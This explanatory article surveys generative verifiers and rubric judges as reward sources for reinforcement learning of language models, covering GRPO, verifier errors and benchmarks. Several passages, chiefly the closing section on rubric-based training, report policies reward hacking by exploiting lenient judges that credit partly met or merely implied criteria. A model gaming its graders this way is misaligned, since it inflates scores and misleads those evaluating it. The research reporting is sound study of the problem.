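# Generative verifiers as reward signals for reinforcement learning beyond verifiable domains

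## Why some training needs a model to score the answers

A generative verifier is a language model that checks an answer and gives its verdict as text. Since 2025, several research groups have used generative verifiers in reinforcement learning to score another language model's attempts during training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, usually called the policy, produces an attempt. An outside check turns the attempt into a number, called the reward, and an update to the policy's parameters then makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

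Reinforcement learning needs a scorer that takes little enough compute to run many thousands of times and is right often enough to learn from. A short program can often score answers in mathematics and programming, but often not in chemistry or finance, where correct answers come in too many forms. Much of what people ask of language models also has no single correct answer. A second model is meant to score the answers that a short program can't.

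### From a verdict to an update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) got its name from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training recipe for an open family of language models. Earlier recipes used a reward model, a network that learns to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a simple check. For a grade-school word problem, a program extracts the final number from the policy's response and compares it with the reference answer. A match scores 10 points and anything else scores 0. For an instruction with a checkable constraint, such as a word limit, a small function tests whether the response obeys it. This requires no worked solutions, and the policy can reach the answer by any route. After RLVR training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the word-problem benchmark GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed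 at 93.5%, where there was little room to improve.

*Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to train on its rewards. RLVR became popular with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most work on generative verifiers also uses.

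GRPO deals with a simple problem. A raw score is hard to learn from, because success on a hard question means more than success on an easy one. PPO handles this by training an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well the policy should do. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where GRPO first appeared, dropped that network. The policy instead makes several attempts at the same question (64 in that paper's own runs), and the group's average serves as the yardstick. The advantage of attempt $i$ is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

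$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's score and $G$ is the number of attempts. Training makes the policy more likely to produce an attempt with a positive advantage and less likely to produce one with a negative advantage. Every token (word or word fragment) in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the update doesn't mark individual reasoning steps as right or wrong, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies*.

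The formula does not depend on where the scores come from. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model to produce them. Replacing a scoring program with a language model therefore changes only that component of the training loop.

### What a wrong verdict does

*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a physics question about how much work it takes to push a 1 kg box one metre along a horizontal surface with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The friction force is 0.5 × 1 × 9.8 = 4.9 newtons, so the reference answer is 4.9 J. If the policy makes four attempts that end with 4.9 J, 4.9 N·m, 9.8 J and 0.5 J, the first two are correct, because a newton-metre of work is a joule, and the other two are wrong.

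A perfect verifier gives the scores 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. The table compares this with two runs in which the verifier makes a single mistake. Each cell shows the score, then the advantage.

| Final answer | Truth | Perfect scoring | 4.9 N·m rejected | 9.8 J accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 J | correct | 1, +1 | 1, +1.73 | 1, +0.58 |
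| 4.9 N·m | correct | 1, +1 | 0, −0.58 | 1, +0.58 |
| 9.8 J | wrong | 0, −1 | 0, −0.58 | 1, +0.58 |
| 0.5 J | wrong | 0, −1 | 0, −0.58 | 0, −1.73 |

Rejecting a correct answer is a false negative. The scores become 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer in newton-metres now gets −0.58, so training discourages it as much as the two wrong answers. The other correct answer gets +1.73, and the policy learns to write "J". This does little harm when only the unit is affected, but it does more when the rejected attempt contained the better reasoning.

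A false positive occurs when the verifier accepts a wrong answer. If it accepts the attempt that ignored the friction coefficient, the scores become 1, 1, 1, 0, and that attempt gets +0.58, the same as the two correct ones. More generally, Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

(The exact figures depend on a convention. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations differ in how they compute the group standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four inside the square root turns +1.73 and −0.58 into +1.5 and −0.5. The signs don't change.)

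Over many groups, some of this damage averages out. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If mistakes are random, a correct attempt scores $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one scores $\rho^+$. The policy learns from the gap between these averages, which shrinks from 1 to $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the gap is 0.7, so the policy still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

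Real verifier errors may not be independent. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) used rule-based checks to score 24,998 groups of eight attempts by a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. One plausible reason is that attempts at the same question tend to end in the same kind of expression, such as an interval or a square root, and a rule that misjudges one misjudges them all. Xin notes that shared difficulty could also produce this clustering, and the data don't separate the two explanations.

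Clustering matters because the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score. If the policy had written "4.9 N·m" in both of its correct attempts, a verifier that can't read the unit would have returned 0, 0, 0, 0, and every advantage would have been zero. About two thirds of Xin's groups had identical scores, many of them surely because the questions were too hard or too easy for the model.

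### Where rules give out

The rejection of 4.9 N·m is a real case reported by Ma and colleagues, in which a rule-based verifier (a program that accepts or rejects answers by fixed matching or symbolic rules) marked the answer false. They report two other rejections, and a physics or mathematics teacher would readily accept all three answers. In one, the reference answer is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", and the rejected response put the same two pressures into a sentence, naming the substances and giving the second figure as 26.32. In the other, the reference answer describes a line in space as x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t, and the rejected response listed the three expressions without the letters in front.

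Better rules can fix individual examples. A programmer can add a line that treats a newton-metre as equal to a joule. But the newton-metre is also the unit of torque, which is not expressed in joules, so the rule has to take the question into account. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give similar pairs in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or 0.5π and 90°, which are equivalent in a geometry problem but not in general. They argue that writing comprehensive rule sets takes time and expertise in each subject, and that even careful ones miss edge cases.

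Even in mathematics, much of the work of checking an answer is finding it in the model's response. *Tulu 3* looked for the final answer in three different ways because models often ignored the requested format. It found that this could raise reported scores on the competition benchmark MATH by up to 10 points compared with looking for a single format, even though the model's mathematics was the same.

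Developers can instead train only on questions whose answers a rule can match, as much of the early work did. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) observes that this limits the amount and variety of training material. Skill in mathematics also may not carry over to other subjects. Ma and colleagues cite a model whose mathematics scores improved significantly after specialised training, while its results on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, fell by 4 to 6%.

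### What the scorer has to compare with

Three situations call for different scorers, and the rest of the subject is easier to follow with them kept apart.

Some tasks have a short reference answer that rules can match, such as a whole number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. A program can check these answers quickly, uses little compute, and returns the same result every time. Coding tasks are similar, with a set of tests in place of the reference answer. There is little reason to use a language model for either, except to catch the occasional correct answer in an unexpected format.

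Some questions have a reference answer, but deciding whether a response matches it takes judgement. The box question is one of these, as are most short-answer questions in the sciences. Somebody has already worked out the correct answer, so the scorer only has to recognise whether two expressions mean the same thing in the context of the question. This is much easier than solving the problem, which is why a fairly small language model has a chance of doing it well.

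Some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence or advising a patient, have no single correct answer, so the scorer has no reference answer to compare a response with. A language model that grades such responses is usually called a judge. It scores either the response's overall quality or how well it meets a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, usually specific to one prompt. A rubric-based score can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria leave out something important.

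Judges often give partial credit, which GRPO can use without modification. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) works through a group of four responses that score 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. Their advantages are about +0.91, −1.51, −0.30 and +0.91. Training therefore makes the half-right response slightly less likely, because its score is below the group's average. In a group that averaged below 0.5, the same score would make the response more likely.

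Whether an answer needs a model to score it depends more on the question's form than on its subject. With four options to choose from, the box question needs only a rule. If it asked for an explanation of friction that a ten-year-old could follow, it would need a model to judge the answer.

### The first generative verifiers

Language models were scoring answers well before the term RLVR existed. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) starts from a common way of improving results after training. A model writes many solutions to a problem, a verifier scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The verifier was typically a language model converted into a classifier, which read the problem and the solution and produced only a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the solution was correct. Zhang and colleagues thought this wasted a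 language model's main ability, which is generating text.

Their simplest alternative adds the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after the solution and trains the model to continue with the right word. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". This probability comes from the model's ordinary prediction of the next token, with no separate scoring component, so the model can easily write out a check of the solution before answering "Yes" or "No". It can also do this several times (32 in most of their experiments), and the score is then the average over those checks.

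One example shows how writing out a check can help a verifier catch an error. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, plus a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. The solution being scored treats $10 as the price of Hulu and Disney Plus together, so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and concludes that Tim saves $42. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The verifier that wrote out its check found the error, and its averaged score was 0.0015.

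That example is hand-picked, and the overall results are less dramatic. The plain yes-or-no version did as well as the classifier or slightly better, and writing out the check gave clearer gains. When verifiers trained only on grade-school problems were used to choose among 32 solutions to each college mathematics question, the written check gave 56.1% correct answers, against 53.0% with the classifier.

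Unlike later verifiers, the one in this work scored solutions without a reference answer, so it had to find mistakes unaided, and it was used only to choose among finished solutions. Zhang and colleagues left its use as a reward in reinforcement learning to future work. That is a harder test than choosing from a fixed set of solutions, because a policy in training can drift towards whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

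Later papers adopted both designs but did not use the same names for them. Zhang and colleagues call both generative because both express the verdict as a predicted word. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* also uses the term in this wide sense. Its verifiers compare an answer with a reference and supply the reward across several subjects, but they are trained without written reasoning to imitate. Huang and colleagues call a verifier generative only if it writes out reasoning. They label xVerify, a language model that outputs its judgement directly, "discriminative", the word Zhang and colleagues had used for the classifier.

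It is more convenient to use "generative verifier" in the wide sense, for any language model that gives its verdict as generated text, and to name each design separately. A reasoning verifier writes out its reasoning before the verdict. A direct-verdict verifier is trained to output only the verdict, which is faster, but it cannot write out intermediate steps such as a unit conversion. When Huang and colleagues warn that generative verifiers are easy to fool, they mean reasoning verifiers. They found direct-verdict verifiers notably more robust.

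## Checking an answer against a reference

The question about pushing a box comes from General-Reasoner, a family of models that Ma and colleagues trained on questions from many subjects. They had to build a large set of questions with reliable reference answers, a verifier small enough to check every attempt, and a rule that turns its verdicts into rewards.

### From web pages to rewards

Ma and colleagues started with WebInstruct, a collection of about 5 million items from StackExchange and educational websites. They went back to the original pages and kept only questions with a clearly identifiable answer written by a person. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to select the questions with short, checkable answers, about 1 million of them. They dropped mathematics questions below university level to keep mathematics from dominating the dataset.

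Next, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, attempted each question eight times. Ma and colleagues removed questions that it failed every time, because the page had probably lost some text or the question was ambiguous, and questions that it answered correctly every time, because they were too easy. About 230,000 questions remained. This filter suits GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of attempts with identical scores, though Gemini's success rate is only a rough guide to what a much smaller policy can do. The filter must also have removed some sound questions that were too hard for Gemini.

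Gemini had also judged whether each of its attempts matched the reference answer, and Ma and colleagues used these verdicts to train their verifier. They considered it too expensive to have Gemini check the policy's answers directly throughout a large training run. They started instead from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an open mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The finished verifier is given the question, the reference answer and the short answer extracted from the policy's response, but not the policy's working, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning passes. It is a reasoning verifier because it writes out some reasoning before ending with "true" or "false".

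If a response contains no recognisable final answer, the reward is −0.5. If the verifier accepts the answer, the reward is 1 minus a length penalty. The penalty is 0.05 for each unit of difference in length between the answer and the reference answer, up to a maximum of 0.5.

Ma and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to discourage excessively long output, but it also lowers the reward for some correct answers of ordinary length. In the chemistry example with two pressures in torr, the verifier accepts the policy's 17-word sentence, but the sentence is more than ten words longer than the reference, so its reward is 0.5 instead of 1. If the other three answers in its group were short and correct, its advantage would be −1.73 and theirs would be +0.58. The policy therefore still learns to copy the format of the reference answers, even though the verifier accepts other formats.

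### How much the verifier adds

The full training recipe raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro from 47.7% to 58.9%. That gain combines the effects of reinforcement learning, the new questions and the verifier. To isolate the verifier's effect, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice for 120 steps, changing only the verifier. One run used their verifier, and the other used Math-Verify, an open-source program that extracts mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equivalent.

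The run with the verifier reached 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 58.1% for the run with rules and 51.6% for the untrained model, so rules alone produced about three quarters of the improvement. The verifier's lead was smaller on the other tests: 39.4% against 37.9% on the graduate-level science test GPQA, 30.5% against 30.1% on the broader SuperGPQA, and 50.4% against 50.0% on a set of mathematics tests. The GPQA difference is three questions out of 198. The run with rules levelled off after about 60 steps, while the run with the verifier was still improving, so longer training might have widened the gap.

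The choice of questions seems to matter at least as much. When Ma and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on the mathematics questions, it scored 35.6% on SuperGPQA, compared with 39.5% when trained on the full set of questions.

They also measured how often each verifier agreed with Gemini. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, their verifier accepted 78.7% and the rules accepted 22.2%. The sample contains no answers that Gemini rejected, so this test can detect false negatives but not false positives, and a program that accepted everything would score 100%. The test also treats Gemini's verdicts, which the verifier had learned from, as the truth.

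Rules failed most often on answers that were lists or free text. They also sometimes failed on multiple-choice questions, when the response gave the wording of an option instead of its letter. The verifier helped most in subjects such as physics and engineering, and less in economics, where more of the questions were multiple choice.

A check that rejects 78% of acceptable answers can still produce most of the improvement. One likely reason is that the few answers it accepts are usually right, so the reward still favors correct answers. The policy can also learn to write its answers in a form that the rules can parse.

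### Training on difficult cases

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier designed to mark benchmark tests. The verifier reads the whole response, finds the final answer itself and outputs only "correct" or "incorrect". The training set contains responses from 15 language models to questions from 17 public tests. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, using two different prompts, and people checked the harder mathematics and any cases where the two labels differed. Chen and colleagues then added variations, such as renumbered options, equivalent mathematical expressions and more than 1,000 patterns for stating a final answer. They trained 14 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the resulting 43,204 examples.

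They also tested whether GPT-4o grades answers more accurately when it writes out its reasoning first. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are correct and the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's F1 from 96.25% to 96.85% on one test set and lowered it from 96.03% to 95.79% on a more varied one. It also increased the cost on the first set from $13.09 to $20.15. For most comparisons with a reference answer, a verdict without written reasoning seems to be enough.

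Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also chose direct verdicts for *CompassVerifier*, but added a third label, "invalid", for faulty questions and for responses that break off, repeat endlessly or refuse to answer. They argue that such responses need separate treatment because they are especially open to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without getting better at the task.

Liu and colleagues' other main idea was to study how verifiers go wrong. Experts checked 5,000 labelled responses and recorded why verdicts had failed, and the team grouped the reasons into more than 20 types. For example, a formula equivalent to the reference answer is usually correct, but not if the question asks for the simplest form. If the reference answer lists several possibilities, one of them is enough unless the question asks for all of them. A language model then generated 24,294 training examples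 based on these patterns.

For another 18,118 examples, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote reference answers in other notations, and a symbolic algebra program checked that the new versions were equivalent. Without these rewritten formulas or the error patterns, the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier had an F1 of 79.8% on its authors' benchmark, VerifierBench. Adding only the formulas raised F1 by 3.0 points, adding only the error patterns raised it by 2.2, and adding both raised it by 3.6, so the two evidently correct many of the same mistakes.

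### Why one verifier scores both 97% and 70%

The smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, has an F1 of 96.7% on the main xVerify test set and 95.3% on the more varied one. On VerifierBench it scores 70.0%, while the largest CompassVerifier, with 32 billion parameters, scores 87.7%. Most of the drop in xVerify's score comes from how Liu and colleagues selected the cases for VerifierBench.

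Liu and colleagues began with more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 language models. Three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judged each response, and the researchers discarded those on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest several times with different prompts. Responses on which its verdicts agreed went into CompassVerifier's training data. People labelled about 5,000 of the responses still in dispute, and after further filtering 2,817 of these became VerifierBench. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, kept the ordinary cases in their test sets.

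A score of 70% on VerifierBench therefore doesn't mean that xVerify gets 30% of ordinary answers wrong. GPT-4.1, a much larger general model, scores 69.8%. Scores also vary greatly with the type of answer. The smallest xVerify scores 96.6% on multiple-choice questions, 22.0% on formulas and 35.0% on sequences. The largest CompassVerifier scores 97.0%, 71.4% and 74.6% on the same three types. One sequence question asks for 17 words in alphabetical order. The response being marked is correct except that it puts "octennial" before "ocean", so a verifier has to compare the lists word by word to notice the error.

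The two groups also defined a correct answer differently. xVerify's human annotators were instructed to judge whether a mathematical answer is equivalent to the reference. Liu and colleagues count an equivalent answer as wrong if the question required a simplified form and the response didn't give one. CompassVerifier was trained on data labelled under the same conventions as its benchmark, VerifierBench, which probably gives it some advantage there. The 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier leads the 8-billion-parameter xVerify by 13 points on VerifierBench, but by 8 on the hard part of VerifyBench, a benchmark from another research group.

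VerifierBench leaves out proofs, open-ended questions, questions with incomplete reference answers, and numerical answers where the acceptable margin of error is unclear. The last group is a problem in the sciences, where some answers are harder to compare than 26.32 torr and 26.3.

The labelling also showed that most of the disputed responses were wrong, which the agreement test for General-Reasoner could not have shown. Liu and colleagues take this as a possible sign that language models are too lenient as verifiers.

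### Training with CompassVerifier

Liu and colleagues then compared several verifiers as reward sources for the same policy, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it with GRPO on difficult mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the results on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on MATH-500, each averaged over 32 attempts per question, along with each verifier's F1 on VerifierBench. All figures are percentages.

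| Source of reward | F1 on VerifierBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 2.7 | 1.8 | 34.1 |
| Math-Verify (rules) | – | 8.9 | 7.2 | 63.1 |
| Verifier from *Crossing the Reward Bridge* | 67.1 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.6 | 19.8 | 16.6 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.2 | 19.6 | 15.4 | 81.6 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 83.4 | 21.2 | 17.3 | 82.2 |
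| CompassVerifier-32B | 87.7 | 21.2 | 17.2 | 83.3 |

Every language model outscored the rules by at least 17 points on MATH-500, a much larger gap than Ma and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues had removed all the problems with whole-number answers from the training set to make the test harder. Rule-based checkers such as Math-Verify are most reliable on those problems, so the gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of mathematics problems.

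Qwen2.5-32B, a general language model with no special training as a verifier, scores less than half as high as CompassVerifier-32B on VerifierBench. Yet on all three tests, the policy trained on its verdicts finished within 2 points of the policy trained with CompassVerifier-32B. On two of the three, it also beat the policy trained with the verifier from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, which scores 25 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B on VerifierBench. This is probably because most verdicts in a training run are about ordinary answers, which VerifierBench leaves out. Qwen2.5-32B also scores lower on the benchmark because it was one of the models whose disagreements decided what went into it. Performance on disputed cases is evidently a poor guide to how well a policy will learn, at least in mathematics.

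xVerify is missing from the table because Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with it. Chen and colleagues tested it as a marker of finished responses, not as a reward, so neither paper shows what a policy would learn from its verdicts.

### Doing without a verifier

A policy assigns a probability to every possible answer, including the reference answer. Several groups have used the reference answer's probability as the reward, which removes the need for a second model.

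Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their method VeriFree. The policy reads the question and writes its reasoning. The training program then puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go and computes how likely the policy was to write it:

$$R = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is the reasoning, $y^*$ is the reference answer and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy assigns. Suppose that after some reasoning about the box, the policy would write the reference answer, "4.9 J", 70% of the time. An exact-match check would give that reasoning a reward of 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives it 0.7 every time. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree removes the randomness of sampling the final answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting updates are never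 noisier than with the exact-match check, and are usually less noisy.

VeriFree also trains the policy to produce the reference answer after its reasoning, weighted by the same probability. Some earlier methods used a fixed weight. If the policy's reasoning concluded that 7 apples were left and the reference answer was 6, these methods would still train the policy to write "6", which teaches it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree gives such cases little weight.

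The proof assumes that only one string is correct. If the reference answer is "4.9 J" and the policy writes "4.9 J" 30% of the time and "4.9 N·m" 60% of the time, 90% of its answers are right, but VeriFree's reward is only 0.3. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent versions of the reference answers to a mathematics training set, the results improved slightly. The effect may be larger in subjects where wording varies more.

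The main VeriFree experiments used only questions from General-Reasoner's data with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. They compared VeriFree with training on the verdicts of Ma and colleagues' verifier, with other settings matched. On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree scored 67.2% against the verifier's 65.9% with an 8-billion-parameter policy, 63.5% against 63.0% with 4 billion, and 46.9% against 47.0% with 1.7 billion. VeriFree therefore did about as well as the verifier and used less computation, on short answers that leave little room for different wording.

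Longer answers are harder for VeriFree because it multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so one unlikely token can make the reward tiny. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) average the probabilities instead. In their example, a three-token answer has probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the score the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so that the policy gets no reward for answers it could already guess.

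Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for General-Reasoner and 49.4% for VeriFree. Their model and General-Reasoner differ in training questions as well as rewards, so the comparison can't show that the verifier caused the gap. They also trained a model with rule-based rewards, which averaged 52.6%, slightly above General-Reasoner. This is another sign that the choice between rules and a verifier may matter less than other parts of training.

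Yu and colleagues also tested the verifier more directly. People marked eight responses to each of 100 questions as correct or wrong, and they measured how well each reward separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike the agreement with Gemini, this measure also counts false positives. On questions from many subjects, rules scored 0.61 and Ma and colleagues' verifier scored 0.69. For a yes-or-no verdict, 0.69 means that the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected average 69%. On mathematics, rules scored higher, at 0.95 against 0.92 for the verifier. The probability reward scored higher than the verifier on both sets, even when a model with half a billion parameters computed it.

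*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) uses the answer that the policy gave, which VeriFree and RLPR both ignore. The policy writes several solutions to the same question, and the method computes how likely each solution is to end in the answer being scored and in the reference answer. The reward is the average probability of the reference answer, with more weight on solutions that are likely to produce the answer being scored. Two answers that tend to follow from the same solutions therefore count as similar, even if they share no words.

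This should help with paraphrases. The reference answer to "Is quantum physics deterministic?" is "No", but a policy might reply that quantum physics is not deterministic. That reply isn't an exact match, but solutions that lead to it may also make "No" fairly likely. The reward still can't exceed the highest probability that any solution gives to the exact reference answer, so a policy that always replies in full sentences would get little reward, however often it was right.

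The method can also reward wrong answers. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, the question is how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3. The correct answer, 14, gets a reward of 0.752, while 13 gets 0.313 and 94 gets almost nothing. In a counting problem, 13 is wrong, but Xiao and colleagues present its reward as a useful sign that it is close. When they trained on questions from many subjects, their reward gave a higher average score than rules, VeriFree or Ma and colleagues' verifier, and only combining their reward with rules did better.

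Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *DARL* that rewards of this kind make a policy overfit to the wording of the reference answers. They had DeepSeek-V3 paraphrase reference answers, checked 2,000 of the paraphrases by hand, and tracked how likely a policy was to produce them during training. The policy trained with RLPR was less likely to produce them than the one trained with their own method, which adds a small reward for answers that differ from the reference within set limits. Across seven tests of logic, programming and writing, the RLPR policy averaged 37.0% and theirs averaged 46.5%. On six reasoning tests, most of which have a single correct answer, the difference was only 1.3 points.

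## Scoring an open-ended answer with a rubric

An open-ended question can have several good answers, even when it comes with a good reference answer. If someone asks how to treat a burn from a hot pan, a doctor's reply shows what other replies should contain, but few good replies would match it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) uses a language model to turn each reference answer into a rubric, which a judge then uses to score the policy's responses.

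### From a reference answer to a reward

The model that writes the rubric receives the question and the reference answer. The prompt specifies 7 to 20 criteria, each a single sentence that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. The model labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum.

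One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. One essential criterion requires the formula, and another requires the recommendation of about 150. Because the criteria contain the answer, the judge needs little medical knowledge to check them, but a mistake in the reference answer would carry over into the criteria and then the reward.

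Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In the first, the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. A response meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake. An invented rubric for the burn question, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, might look like this:

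| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes | essential | 1.0 |
| Says to cover the burn with a clean, non-stick dressing | important | 0.7 |
| Mentions a painkiller such as paracetamol | optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids recommending ice or butter | pitfall | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 2.9. A response that leaves out only the painkiller scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. A response that leaves out only the cooling, the most important step, scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, the same as a response that recommends only the cooling. Even an irrelevant response gets 0.31, because it doesn't recommend ice or butter. GRPO would reinforce the response without the cooling if the other attempts in its group scored lower.

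One solution is to give no reward to a response that fails an essential criterion, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does. The response without the cooling would then get 0 instead of 0.66. For criteria with a definite value, such as a time, a language model copies the value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. On questions about images, the full method, of which the zero-reward rule is only one part, beat RLVR by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points over 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data.

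In Gunjal and colleagues' second approach, the judge reads the response and the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives one grade from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. Because the weights aren't fixed, the judge can decide that leaving out the cooling ruins the response. This approach gave the best results overall, but the weighted sum makes it easier to see why a response got its score.

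### What the rubric adds

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows the model's test scores after training with four kinds of reward, all using a single overall grade.

| | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
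|---|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Judge with a generated rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The judge sees the reference answer in the top row, and the model that writes the rubric sees it in the bottom row. The reference answer alone adds 7.8 points over the plain judge, and the rubric alone adds 8.1. Each adds about 4 points when the other is already present, so they are about equally useful and their benefits overlap. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperforms a judge with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points.

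The physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, slightly less than the generated ones. The difference may be noise, because apparently the same setup with generated rubrics scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another. In the second comparison, removing the pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%, and removing the labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

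A bigger doubt is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards in training and graded the trained models on HealthBench. If it tends to credit criteria that a response doesn't meet, a policy can learn to exploit this, and its HealthBench score will rise too. This can't explain all the gains, because the policy trained on science rubrics also improved on GPQA, a multiple-choice test, where it beat the policy trained with a plain judge by up to 7% in relative terms.

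### When the judge is wrong

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used different judges for training and evaluation. They trained another 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's responses with the same rubrics, but these grades did not affect training.

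On responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of the medical criteria and 24% of the science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on 8% in both subjects. The weaker judge's errors mattered much more during training. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

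These shares cover only new credits, so they don't mean that most of the policy's total reward was undeserved. HealthBench scores give a better idea of the overall effect. The untrained model scored 21.4%. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, reached 29.3% after 200 steps but fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 31.6%.

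Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the response met only part of a requirement. In the burn example, it might credit a response that recommends running water but doesn't say for how long. In 35% it credited something that the response only implied, and in 29% it accepted a statement on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same. Rubric writers could probably prevent some of these errors by splitting criteria that combine several requirements.

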